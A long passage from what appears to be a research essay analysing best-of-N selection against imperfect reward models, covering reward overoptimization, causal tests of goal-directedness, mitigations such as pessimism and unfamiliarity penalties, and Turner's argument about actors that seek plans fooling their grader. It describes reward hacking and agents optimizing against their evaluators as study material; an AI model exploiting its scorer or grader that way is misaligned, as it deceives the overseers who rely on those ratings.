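At N = 1 there is no selection to explain. At N = 11, 22, 53 and 100, the proxy best predicts the chosen answer, and by N = 100 it accounts for nearly all of the difference between the composite's outputs and the generator's. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, under its assumptions, best-of-N approximates an exponential tilt by the rating, so a good fit at large N is unsurprising.

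Gold starts as the second-best description, and error overtakes it at N = 22. The composite still produces much better answers there than the generator alone, with an expected gold score of 0.60 against a baseline of 0.18. At N = 53, expected gold has just fallen to its baseline, and gold's gain is zero to two decimal places. After that, the composite looks as if it were minimising quality.

### Ratings count only by their order

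The proxy's lead in the table depends partly on how the ratings are spaced. If the scorer gave exploits a 10 and left the other ratings unchanged, best-of-N would output exactly the same answers, because their order would be the same. But the proxy's gain at N = 11 would fall from 1.04 to 0.33, well below gold's 0.63. When b is large, an exponential tilt by the new ratings gives far more probability to exploits than to ordinary or good answers. Only a small b therefore fits, and a small b does little to favour good answers over ordinary ones.

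The difference comes from how best-of-N reweights answers. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) compares it with a tilt, which multiplies an answer's probability by a factor proportional to exp(βr), where r is the answer's rating. Best-of-N instead multiplies the probability by the factor derived earlier, N·u^(N−1), which depends only on the answer's percentile u.

A version of the test that looks at whole pools avoids this problem. It treats the N candidates as the options and measures how well each goal predicts which one wins. A random pick from the pool is the same as a single unselected answer, so a uniform guess is now the right comparison and the original MEG applies unchanged. With a very large β, the proxy model puts all its probability on the top-rated candidate, or splits it equally if candidates tie for the top rating. It therefore predicts the winner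 as well as any model can, whatever the N and however the ratings are spaced.

In the invented example with N = 2, the two candidates differ in kind in 32% of pools. The proxy goal improves prediction by 0.22 nats, the maximum possible, compared with 0.14 for gold and 0.01 for error. Gold does well because most mixed pairs consist of a good answer and an ordinary one, and it correctly predicts which of those is chosen.

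The proxy is the best predictor in this version by construction, since the selection rule uses nothing else. The gains of gold and error are more informative because they show how well someone who didn't know the rule could predict the chosen answer by assuming that the composite pursued quality, or the scorer's mistakes.

### Why gold gets a minus sign

Each model in the table uses only one quantity, and in this example the answers with the largest errors also have the lowest gold scores. The gold model can therefore predict the choice of exploits only by predicting the choice of low-scoring answers, which explains the minus sign at N = 100. The sign doesn't show that the composite penalizes quality.

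Fitting gold and error together separates their effects. Give each a weight, so that an answer's probability is proportional to q(y) · exp(a · gold + c · error), and choose the weights that best predict the outputs. With three kinds of answer, two weights are enough to fit best-of-N exactly:

| N | Weight on gold (a) | Weight on error (c) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 22.7 | 16.3 |

The composite has positive weights on both gold and error at N = 11 and N = 100, because selection is by rating, and gold and error both add to the rating. Of two answers that the scorer overrates by the same amount, the composite favours the better one, more strongly at N = 100 than at N = 11. The weight on gold is never negative, as it would be if the composite selected against quality.

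Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of calculation in *IR³* to study models trained by reinforcement learning. They compare a model's answers before and after training and infer the reward that would explain the change, assuming that training multiplied each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β), up to a constant factor. The inferred reward is then the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability after training to its probability before, up to scale and an added constant. In their experiments, the inferred reward had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the reward used in training.

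Applied to the invented example, that method would recover the scorer's ranking at any N above 1. At N = 11, the logarithm is −2.2 for ordinary answers, 1.4 for good ones and 2.3 for exploits. At N = 100, it is −22.1, 0.7 and 4.1. The gaps change a lot, but the order stays the same. If the composite's goal had moved from quality to error as N grew, the inferred reward would have ranked good answers above exploits at small N and below them at large N.

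### A changed goal and a revealed one

A composite's goal does not change as N grows, because best-of-N always makes the same choice from the same candidates. People may say its goal has become the errors because its answers get worse and, as the gains in the table show, error becomes a much better predictor than gold. Even at N = 2, best-of-N outputs the exploit when given a good answer and an exploit. But only 0.38% of pairs consist of one of each, so an observer could watch hundreds of outputs without seeing this happen.

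What changes with N is which comparisons decide the outcome. The difference in proxy score between two answers is always the difference in gold plus the difference in error:

| Comparison | Proxy | Gold | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer over ordinary answer | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Exploit over good answer | +1 | −2 | +3 |

In a small pool, the choice is usually between ordinary and good answers, and the good ones are rated higher entirely because of their quality. A pool of 100 almost always contains at least one good answer, so ordinary answers have no chance, and the outcome depends on whether the pool also contains an exploit. If it does, the scorer's error decides which is chosen. "The goal becomes the errors" therefore fairly describes what separates the last few candidates, but it misdescribes the criterion, which is the same at every N. The composite rates exploits above good answers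 even when N is small, but a small pool is less likely to contain one.

Error can also predict the chosen answer better than gold while the winner's quality is still rising. In the earlier case of normally distributed scores with independent error, the gain is half the square of the winner's average advantage in standard deviations. At N = 100 the proxy gains 3.14 nats. If gold and error have equal variances, each gains 1.57. If error has three times the variance of gold, error gains 2.36 and gold 0.79. The gains keep these proportions at every N, so in the second case error always predicts three times as well as gold, even though the winner's quality keeps rising with N.

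By N = 1,000 in the invented example, almost every output is an exploit, and exploits have the highest rating, the largest error and the lowest quality of anything the generator writes. "Maximise the rating", "maximise the error" and "minimise quality" therefore all predict the same answer, so the predictive test can no longer distinguish between them. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) notes that researchers who infer rewards from behaviour have studied this problem as "partial identifiability". Beigi and colleagues also acknowledge that several reward functions can lead to the same policy. Dennett accepted that two rival interpretations of a system might predict it about equally well, and thought that in such cases there may be no fact about which is right.

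But this tie depends on what the generator writes. Suppose that 1% of its answers were disasters, reducing the share of ordinary answers from 80% to 79%. Disasters have a gold score of −4, but the scorer rates them 0, the same as ordinary answers. It would therefore overrate a disaster by four points, one more than an exploit. At very large N, the composite would still output only exploits, and the proxy's gain would still approach its maximum of 4.61 nats. But the error model would now assign a probability of about 63% to a disaster, and its gain would reach only 2.73 nats. So answers that the composite never outputs at very large N can show that it isn't selecting for errors.

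A good test therefore needs answers on which the candidate goals disagree. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions, including that the observer can design the situations in which the agent acts. Even then, it is hard to tell a goal from a slightly more specific version of itself, as Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*.

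### The scores that averaged curves leave out

Nobody can run this comparison from the published curves alone. With many prompts and a single b for all of them, the formula for the gain becomes

$$G_u(N) = \max_b\ \Big\{\, b \cdot \text{average of } \mathbb{E}_N[u] \;-\; \text{average of } \log \mathbb{E}_q\big[e^{b\,u}\big] \Big\},$$

where both averages are over prompts. A curve of proxy or gold scores supplies the first average. The second depends on how the scores of the generator's individual answers are distributed on each prompt, and the curves don't show this. They show only the sign of the gain, which depends on whether the curve is above or below its baseline.

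The missing information matters most for error. At N = 11 in the invented example, the winners' average proxy score is 0.31 higher than their average gold score, entirely because the scorer overrates about one winner in ten by three points. If it instead overrated every winner by 0.31, the gap between the curves would be the same at that N, but error would affect which answer wins very differently.

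If the scores are normally distributed, the rise in the gold curve and the standard deviation are enough to estimate how much of the selection gold accounts for. The invented scorer's gold score peaked at N = 147, after 4 nats of selection, with a gain of one standard deviation. If gold were normally distributed with that standard deviation on each prompt, it would account for 0.5 of the 4 nats, so even at the peak, this composite's choices would be predictable mainly from something other than quality. But the estimate relies on the assumption of normality, which is least reliable for the rare answers that overoptimization usually depends on.

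Aouad and colleagues collected the kind of data that the full test needs, with pools of 8,192 answers per prompt. They also fitted exponential tilts to these pools, weighting each answer in proportion to exp(β × proxy score) as an idealised substitute for reinforcement learning. Peak gold scores grew with the amount of training data in much the same way as under best-of-N. However, their results are averages over prompts, and they tilted only by the proxy.

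To complete the test, one would sort each pool by proxy score and use the 2022 experiment's formula to calculate how often the answer at each rank is chosen for a given N. The next step would be to fit tilts by proxy, gold and error to these frequencies and compare the gains. To avoid penalising the proxy for the spacing of its scores, one could replace each score with its rank in the pool, or predict which answers are chosen from smaller pools drawn from the 8,192.

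Yano and colleagues' mathematics and programming problems would provide a second data set, but their gold standard has only two values. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* warns that replacing a finer variable with a two-valued one can affect the score. If half of the generator's answers are correct, gold can gain at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, even if every selected answer is correct. In the earlier example, where accuracy rose from 50% to 71% at N = 10, gold gains only 0.09 of the 1.40 nats of selection. Much of the remainder reflects choices among correct answers or among incorrect ones, which a two-valued gold standard cannot rank.

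## What the system responds to when one part is changed

By N = 1,000 in the invented example, pursuing the highest rating, the largest error or the lowest quality would lead to the same answers, so watching more outputs can't show which goal the system pursues. To find out, we can change either what counts as quality or how the scorer rates answers, and see whether the output changes.

Experiments of this kind underlie Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent as a system that would adapt if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit qualifies, because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe doesn't qualify, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A test based only on what a system actually does can wrongly classify the rock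 as an agent, because the rock stops the water as well as a plug would. Kenton and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier definition based on how much a goal helps to compress a description of the system's behaviour.

### The mouse on the ice

In the simplest example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the chosen direction 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.30, so it should choose right.

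Two kinds of variable describe this situation. Object-level variables, as Kenton and colleagues call them, record what happens on one run, such as which way the mouse chose, where it ended up and whether it got the cheese. Each of these has a mechanism variable, which is the rule that produces it. The three mechanisms are how the mouse chooses, how slippery the ice is and how likely the cheese is to be on each side.

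Suppose the mouse has learned to head right, and an experimenter moves the cheese to the left for a single run. This changes only an ordinary variable, and the mouse still heads right. If the experimenter instead puts the cheese on the left in 90% of all runs, the mechanism has changed. The mouse can learn this from experience, so it starts heading left. It would also start heading left if the cheese stayed mostly on the right but the ice made the mouse slip 75% of the time. Only changes to mechanisms test for a goal, because only they give the system a chance to adapt.

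A further experiment separates the goal from the means. Suppose the experimenter hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. The mouse then has no reason to adapt to slipperier ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. A variable counts as part of the goal if the system still adapts to changes in that variable's mechanism after the experimenter has cut off everything downstream of it, and stops adapting when the system's choice no longer affects anything.

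### Changing the standard, then the scorer

The same test applies to best-of-N, which is not among the paper's examples. Here, the test is to identify which mechanisms affect the choice of which candidate to output. In the invented example, 80% of the generator's answers are ordinary (gold 0, rating 0), 19% are good (gold 1, rating 1) and 1% are exploits (gold −1, rating 2).

Suppose that the good answers are detailed explanations and the ordinary ones are brief. The designer now decides that brief answers are better, so ordinary answers get a gold score of 1 and detailed ones get 0, while exploits stay at −1. Because the scorer hasn't changed, the composite still produces the same mix of answers at every N. At N = 11, selection raised expected gold from 0.18 to 0.70 under the old standard, but lowers it from 0.79 to −0.02 under the new one.

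The result is the same at small N, where the original gold curve was still rising. It rose because the scorer's ratings agreed with the designer's standard on most answers in small pools. No part of the composite measured answers against that standard.

The table compares this change with two changes to the scorer. Each cell gives the shares of ordinary, good and exploit answers in the output, under their original names.

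| Change | Output at N = 11 | Output at N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% / 81% / 10% | 0% / 37% / 63% |
| New standard, same scorer | 9% / 81% / 10% | 0% / 37% / 63% |
| Same standard, scorer now rates exploits at −1 | 10% / 90% / 0% | 0% / 100% / 0% |
| New standard, scorer retrained on new labels | 90% / 0% / 10% | 37% / 0% / 63% |

In the third row, an engineer corrects the scorer's one mistake, and exploits disappear from the output. In the last row, the designer collects new labels and retrains the scorer, which now rates ordinary answers at 1 and detailed ones at 0. The designer's change of mind now affects the output. The scorer still rates exploits at 2, because they make up only one answer in a hundred and the new labels included too few to correct this. Most answers already suit the designer before selection, so selection has little to add, and expected gold peaks at 0.93 at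 N = 3 and then falls.

How closely the output follows the designer's standard therefore depends on the new labels. A designer who changed the standard but collected only a few hundred labels might see little difference, because the 2022 proxies needed about 2,000 comparisons to learn much.

The scorer's errors don't have their own row because an experimenter can change an error only by changing the rating or the gold score. Changing only the gold score changes the errors but not the output, because an error affects which answer wins only as part of the rating. Changing the ratings can change both the errors and the output. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to choose logically independent variables, so that setting one never rules out a value of another. The gold score, rating and error together break this rule, since any two determine the third.

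The rating also meets the two further conditions for a goal. The composite would pick the same answer even if nobody read it, so its choice doesn't depend on anything downstream of the rating. If the scorer gave every answer the same number, the choice could no longer affect the rating and would no longer depend on what that number was.

### Whether training belongs to the system

This verdict assumes that the scorer is finished. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The existing thermostat doesn't adapt, so by their definition it is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the altered heater, they would probably have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They make the same distinction for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because the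 trained policy is frozen and only the training process would respond to a different environment.

Like a thermostat, best-of-N with a frozen scorer does not respond to a change in its designer's standard. If the system also includes the people who label answers and retrain the scorer, such a change can affect the output.

Both descriptions can be accurate. The paper illustrates this with actor–critic reinforcement learning, in which an actor chooses actions using a critic's estimates of their reward, and training adjusts the critic to match the actual rewards. If the critic is held fixed, changing the environment does not affect the actor. The test finds two agents, an actor whose goal is a high estimate and a critic whose goal is an accurate one. A coarser model with a single reward-seeking agent is also correct. Selection and scorer training are related in much the same way. Selection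 follows the ratings, training fits the ratings to the labels, and a coarse description can combine the two into one system that follows the labels.

If an assistant pursues X because its principal wants X, and switches to Y when the principal does, its goal seems to have always been "whatever the principal wants" rather than X. A composite resembles this assistant if engineers keep retraining its scorer on fresh labels. If they train the scorer only once, the composite stays tied to the labels they had at the time. Even with regular retraining, the composite follows the labels rather than the designer's wishes, so a change in those wishes has no effect unless the annotators' instructions also change.

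The designer can also respond without retraining anything, by measuring gold scores and using whichever N gives the highest. If the standard changes, the designer may choose a different N, which can change the output. But changing N only makes selection stronger or weaker, and the scorer still ranks the answers in the same order.

The narrower system boundary, which excludes the designer, is the right one for interpreting the curves. In the best-of-N experiments described so far, the scorer stayed the same as N grew, with no retraining between the rise in the gold score and its fall. A designer who would notice the fall and retrain the scorer may belong to a larger system that pursues quality, but those experiments did not include that larger system.

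### Scorers that measure a real outcome

Some scorers measure an outcome directly, so they need no retraining when the world changes. Suppose a newspaper generates N headlines for a story, shows each one to 100 readers and publishes the headline with the most clicks. If readers' tastes change, the newspaper immediately starts publishing different headlines. By the causal test, this composite tracks what readers click on, unlike one that scores headlines with a frozen model of readers' tastes.

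Kenton and colleagues discuss a case between these two. Critics of recommendation systems worry that a system rewarded for clicks could push users towards extreme views, because such users are easier to predict. Some researchers proposed rewarding the system for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues reply that whether this helps depends on how the model was built. If engineers fitted it to past clicks, as is common, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the model and, through it, the recommendations. The system would then be adapting to its own influence on people, which they count as influencing people in a goal-directed way. A user model built another way might not create this link.

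When the scorer uses a live measurement, the only gap left is between what it measures and what the designer wanted. A misleading headline may get the most clicks and leave readers worse informed. A scorer that runs each candidate program and picks the fastest would favour a program that skips part of its task.

Live measurements are also noisy. If 100 headlines all have a true click rate of 5% and each is tested on 100 readers, the winner's measured rate will typically be about 11%. Like other errors unrelated to quality, this noise makes selection less effective but can't lower average quality below the baseline.

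### A less greedy selection rule

The selection rule can change too, while the generator and scorer stay the same. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse what best-of-N can achieve with an imperfect scorer and propose a replacement for "take the maximum". They measure regret, which is how far the average true quality of the output falls short of some better policy. For best-of-N they prove that, up to a constant factor and once N is large enough,

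$$\text{regret} \;\lesssim\; R_{\max}\,\frac{C\,\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon^2)}{N} \;+\; \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

R_max is the top of the rating scale, and ε² is the scorer's mean squared error on the generator's ordinary answers. C measures coverage, and it is large if the better policy relies on answers that the generator rarely writes.

The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain an excellent answer. The second term grows, because best-of-N can make any given answer up to N times as common. If the scorer errs only on answers that become N times as common, the mean squared error is N times as large among the winners as among the generator's answers. In the invented example, the mean squared error is 0.09 among the generator's answers and 0.94 among the winners at N = 11, close to the limit of 11 × 0.09 = 0.99.

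Raising N therefore makes the composite search more widely, but it also lets the output move further from ordinary answers, where the scorer is reliable. Huang and colleagues prove that even with the best N, the regret of best-of-N can be of order ε^(2/3), while their method achieves order ε when coverage is good. If ε is 0.01, these are about 0.05 and 0.01, ignoring constants.

Their method, inference-time pessimism, separates the two jobs by adding a second parameter, β:

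1. Draw N answers and rate them.
2. Give each answer the weight max(0, (r − λ)/β), where r is its rating. Choose the threshold λ so that the weights average 1.
3. Draw new answers one at a time, and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight. Output the first one accepted, or an unselected answer if none of the N new draws is.

With enough samples, this comes close to maximising the expected rating minus β times the χ² divergence, a measure of distance from the generator that penalises large increases in an answer's probability especially heavily. A larger N makes the approximation more accurate but doesn't make the selection any stronger. In the invented example, unlimited sampling gives:

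| β | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Expected gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 34% | 3% | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0% | 90% | 10% | 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 0% | 76% | 24% | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 100% | −1.0 |

Further sampling doesn't make the result worse at β = 0.2 or β = 0.01. At β = 0.2, the result is better than best-of-N's peak of 0.70, but at β = 0.01, the composite outputs only exploits. The method therefore requires choosing β well instead of choosing N well.

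Unlike best-of-N, pessimism depends on the size of the ratings, not just their order. If the scorer rated exploits at 10 instead of 2, pessimism with β = 0.2 would output an exploit 48% of the time instead of 10%.

Huang and colleagues tested both rules on the GSM8K mathematics problems, using the open reward model OASST and several generators. As N grew, accuracy rose and then fell with best-of-N, but it didn't fall with pessimism, where the average rating stopped climbing at a level set by β. The theorem allows some decline, since a composite that starts above the guaranteed level can fall back to it, but no lower.

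### When plain best-of-N is already good enough

Pessimism compares less well with best-of-N when N is well chosen. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) reports that well-tuned best-of-N mostly did better in the earlier experiments, either in quality or in the number of samples it needed. Block is also an author of the earlier paper, so this assessment doesn't come from a rival group.

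Sriraman and Block explain the mismatch by questioning the earlier theory's measure of success, average quality. Average quality depends on how bad a bad answer is, but people usually evaluate language models by win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins. The paper defines win rate as the chance that the selected answer is truly better than a random answer from the generator, with ties counting half. It also measures the scorer by comparisons, using how often it disagrees with the true standard about which of two ordinary answers is better.

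In the invented example, the scorer gets only 2% of random pairs wrong. The win rate of best-of-N rises from 50% at N = 1 to a peak of 77% at N = 12, then falls to 33% at N = 100. If each exploit did a hundred times as much harm, with a gold score of −100, the win rates would not change, because exploits already lost to every other kind of answer. But expected gold at N = 11 would drop from 0.70 to about −9.7. Designers worried about rare disasters should therefore not rely on win rates.

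Sriraman and Block prove that, among methods that only sample and rate answers, best-of-N with the right N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor in the win rate it can guarantee. When answers are simply right or wrong, average quality is equivalent to win rate, so plain best-of-N is near-optimal by that measure too. These results require a well-chosen N, and best-of-N still overoptimizes if N is too large.

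To prevent this, the paper proposes a simpler rule than pessimism, which is to rank the N answers by rating and pick one at random from the top N/M. With M = 5 and 1,000 samples, the composite picks at random from the 200 highest-rated answers. In the invented example, the top fifth consists of all the good answers and all the exploits, so the output is good about 95% of the time, and expected gold stays at about 0.90 however many more samples the composite draws. With M = 100, the top hundredth is nearly all exploits, so here too the designer has to choose a parameter well. The paper's case for this rule is theoretical, and the paper predicts that best-of-N will remain more common where quality doesn't have to be maintained as N grows.

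### A penalty for unfamiliar answers

The method in *From Curiosity to Caution*, by Yu, Wu and Block, still picks the highest-rated answer, but it first lowers the rating of answers that look unlike the generator's usual ones, since the reward model is least reliable on those. Ensembles with a disagreement penalty do something similar, but this method needs only one reward model.

The method measures unfamiliarity with a second, usually smaller network. When the reward model reads an answer, its inner layers turn the text into a long list of numbers. The researchers train the second network to predict one layer's numbers from the same text, using answers that the generator wrote to ordinary prompts. This training needs no human labels. The network predicts well on familiar kinds of answer and badly on strange ones, so the squared size of its mistake can serve as the penalty:

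$$\text{adjusted rating} = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\lVert \text{prediction} - \text{actual} \rVert^2.$$

The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the generator, OASST as the reward model and values of N up to 512. The researchers trained the second network only on GSM8K prompts. They tested it on GSM8K, the harder mathematics problems of MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, a set of reasoning tasks outside mathematics. Each cell in the table below gives the highest accuracy at any N, then the accuracy at N = 512.

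| Task | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

With the penalty, accuracy still falls, but by less. On GSM8K it falls by 1.5 percentage points instead of 7.7. (The text of *From Curiosity to Caution* describes GSM8K accuracy as improving monotonically, which doesn't match the paper's table.) On BigBench-Hard, accuracy still falls by 7.5 points with the combined method, about half the drop with the reward model alone.

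In one example, the answer that the reward model rated highest out of 1,000 was a long, step-by-step solution to a laundry problem, and it was wrong. The penalty moved it down to 996th place. In another, the penalty moved a short, correct answer about a pet shop, in the format the prompt had asked for, from 976th place to first. Part of the gain may come from format alone, if answers in the wrong format are harder to mark as correct.

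The penalty has to be sensitive to the right kind of unusualness in an answer. When the second network learned to predict the output of a randomly initialised network instead of the reward model's own layers, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9% at any weighting. Larger second networks made smaller prediction errors but led to slightly worse selections. The researchers attribute this to the larger networks also predicting well on unusual answers, which meant the penalty no longer singled those answers out.

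In all three tasks, the penalty alone did better than the reward model alone. A composite that uses only the penalty has no estimate of quality and outputs the most familiar-looking answer. It pursues familiarity by the causal test, yet it gave the designer more correct answers than a composite built around a model of human preferences. So a composite can serve the designer's goal well without pursuing it. This is also true of composites that use pessimism or choose randomly from the top answers. These rules limit how far the output can follow the ratings, but changing the designer's standard has no effect on the output until someone changes the scorer or the settings.

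### What the generator contributes

The generator determines which candidates the scorer evaluates. Gao and colleagues compared generators with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found nearly the same gap between the proxy and gold scores for both, although a more capable generator might be expected to expose more of the scorer's weaknesses.

This makes sense if neither generator had any information about the scorer, and some of their answers just happened to be ones it overrated. A more capable generator generally writes better answers, but there is no particular reason to expect more of them to be overrated by this scorer. Best-of-N can select an overrated answer only when there is one in the pool.

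How often they turn up matters a great deal, though. The next table keeps the invented scorer and the 19% share of good answers, and varies only the share of exploits:

| Exploits among the generator's answers | Best N | Expected gold at best N | Expected gold at N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 22 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| 1% | 11 | 0.70 | −0.27 |
| 10% | 2 | 0.12 | −1.00 |

Reinforcement learning against the scorer could move a generator down this table, because answers that exploit the scorer's mistakes get the highest ratings and training makes highly rated answers more common. Best-of-N would then sample from a generator that already produces more of these exploits, so even a small N could do harm.

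In ordinary best-of-N, replacing the scorer changes which candidate is selected but not what the generator writes. If engineers train the generator against the scorer, replacing the scorer and training again would change the candidates themselves. The trained generator is still frozen, like the thermostat, so the adaptation happens during training.

A generator that could work out how the scorer rates answers, for instance from a description in its prompt, could write to get a high rating even at N = 1, and could start writing differently as soon as the description changed. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the generator would then itself be an agent, with a goal that might differ from the rating by which the composite selects.

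## Wrong goal, or failed attempt at the right one

Suppose best-of-1,000 outputs a confident, wrong answer because the scorer rated it above everything else in the pool. On the wrong-goal reading, the composite sought a high rating and got one, while on the failed-attempt reading, it sought a good answer and misjudged this one. Two people can agree on how best-of-N works and on every point of the curve, and still disagree about which reading is right. They differ over what it takes to have a goal, and often over what will happen when the search gets much stronger.

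### An actor that wants high grades

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, has argued for a version of the wrong-goal reading, although his target wasn't best-of-N. He considers designs with two parts, an actor that proposes plans and a grader that rates them. Designers who want diamonds might train the actor to propose plans that the grader expects to produce many diamonds. Turner argues that if this training succeeds completely, the actor will care about the grader's output and not at all about diamonds. A plan can get a high grade because it would make many diamonds or because the grader misjudges it, so the actor will look for inputs that fool the grader, whatever the grader was built to measure.

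Turner illustrates this with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about doing what she would judge to be hard work, or about working hard. The boy has a reason to exploit flaws in her judgment only in the first case. Turner thinks the difference is one of kind. If one fanatic loves pink diamonds and another loves white ones, their goals differ, but both would make diamonds if they were intelligent enough. He expects an equally intelligent agent devoted to evaluations of diamonds to make none.

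Turner would rather give the agent values of its own. His forum post *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* defines a value as something that influences decisions across a range of situations. For example, a taste for candy can lead someone to get plenty of candy even though the taste doesn't describe anything perfectly or completely.

His argument concerns what an agent is trying to do, so it doesn't cover every use of grades. Rewarding an agent in training whenever it touches a diamond shapes its habits, but doesn't necessarily make it want rewards. The argument also doesn't apply to someone who thinks of a few plans and picks the one with the best gut feeling, because they aren't trying to find whatever possible plan would give them the strongest gut feeling. He also expects the problem to be mild when an agent has only a few possible actions.

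The argument doesn't apply to best-of-N with an ordinary generator, for the same reason it doesn't apply to the person with a few plans. The generator isn't trying to get a high rating, and neither the scorer nor the selection rule generates candidates.

### Can a larger N cross the line?

Turner's second worry doesn't depend on motives. If a system picks the top-graded plan out of all possible plans, its grader has to judge every plan well, including the most misleading one possible. He thinks people are very unlikely (about 5%) to train a grader that is secure against an actor of comparable intelligence.

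Raising N makes best-of-N more likely to select an answer that the scorer overrates, but at no N does it start trying to fool the scorer. With unlimited samples, it outputs the top-rated answer among everything the generator can write, so any serious overrating will eventually matter. Suppose the generator writes a certain exploit once in a million answers. The chance that a pool contains it is about 1 in 10,000 at N = 100 and reaches one half at about N = 693,000. An actor that knew about the scorer's weakness could write the same exploit on its first attempt.

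A small N doesn't guarantee safety either. One critic in the forum discussion pointed out that choosing among two or three plans doesn't make an agent safe, because something had to produce those plans. The same applies to best-of-3 if engineers have already trained the generator against the scorer.

Another commenter compared the actor and grader to charities applying to a grant-maker. Funders read many proposals, some written to exploit their tastes, but they try to improve their evaluations rather than conclude that picking the best proposal is hopeless. Turner replied that funders must deal with applicants who want money, but the designer of a new system can leave such applicants out. In ordinary best-of-N, the model generating the samples is like applicants who have never heard of the funder, so any proposal that appeals to the funder's weaknesses does so by chance.

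Best-of-N also does not favor answers because they are overrated. If an excellent answer and an exploit get the same rating, a system trying to fool its scorer would choose the exploit, but best-of-N favors neither. So the composite follows the ratings, as the wrong-goal reading holds, but "looking for inputs that fool the scorer" implies a motive that a sampler does not have.

### Grades and slightly wrong values

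The main reply to Turner was that selecting strongly for any slightly wrong target causes the same trouble, whether the target is a grade or a value. The mother who tries to instil a love of hard work might get a son who loves difficult tasks and keeps enrolling in harder courses while his marks fall. Designers who try to reward an agent for making diamonds might accidentally reward it for making pictures of diamonds, or pretty, transparent rocks, and the agent might then fill the world with quartz.

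Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect, because they aren't under the same pressure as a grader. *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* states, "Values steer optimization; they are not optimized against." An agent that cares about diamonds has a reason to avoid plans that would trick it into thinking it had made some. His critic replied that a wrong value would also steer the optimisation, and that this is what makes it dangerous.

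A supporter of Turner's view then argued that fewer things have to go right with values than with a grader. Designers only have to instil the right values, whereas they would have to build a grader that the actor can't exploit and also get the actor to follow it. The critic doubted that instilling values and building a good grader were separate problems. To instil the right values, designers have to tell good plans from bad ones during training, and if they can do that reliably, they already have a good grader. The supporter eventually accepted that the advantage of values wasn't obvious, though he still found them more promising.

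For best-of-N, the distinction makes no difference to the output. Suppose a single model did both the sampling and the scoring, writing N private drafts and showing the user the one it scored highest. We would probably call the scorer the model's taste, and say that the model had slightly wrong values rather than that it chased a grade. The same drafts would still win, and the gold curve would have the same shape. The curve therefore supports the critic's general point about strong selection by an imperfect ranking. It can't show whether Turner is right about agents that think about their own goals, because best-of-N involves no such thinking.

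### Disappointed by the winner

The failed-attempt reading has a respectable basis in decision theory. In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described what they called the optimizer's curse. If someone makes unbiased estimates of the value of several options and chooses the option with the highest estimate, that option will, on average, be worth less than estimated.

The proof takes one line. Let i be the option with the highest estimate and j the option that is really best. Then

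$$\mathbb{E}[\text{estimate of } i] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\text{estimate of } j] \;=\; \text{value of } j \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\text{value of } i].$$

For example, if three options are all worth 0 and the estimates have normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With a hundred such options, it averages 2.5. So a company that sincerely wants profit can still overestimate the profit from the project it picks as the most promising of a hundred.

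Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. Before comparing the options, the decision-maker combines each estimate with a prior belief about how good such options usually are, and relies less on the estimate when it is less reliable. Suppose that answers have gold scores with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the scorer is more reliable on familiar answers than on strange ones:

| Answer | Rating | Variance of the error | Corrected estimate |
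|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2 | 0.25 | 1.6 |
| Strange | 3 | 4 | 0.6 |

The corrected estimates come from the regression formula for normally distributed error. A Bayesian who wanted quality would choose the familiar answer, while plain best-of-N chooses the strange one. The Bayesian wouldn't expect to be disappointed, because a corrected estimate already allows for the likely error.

When the scorer is equally reliable on every answer, the correction shrinks all the ratings by the same fraction, so the winner stays the same. A Bayesian who wanted quality would then choose exactly as best-of-N does, which fits the failed-attempt reading. But in this case the gold curve never turns down. The optimizer's curse explains why the gap between the proxy and gold curves grows, but not why the gold curve would fall.

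A fall in quality as the pool grows is hard to reconcile with competent pursuit of quality. Someone who wanted good answers and knew how reliable the scorer was could ignore the extra candidates, so a larger pool could never lower the quality they should expect. In the invented example, they would know that the top-rated answers are exploits and would rank them last, which would have the same effect as correcting the scorer's mistake.

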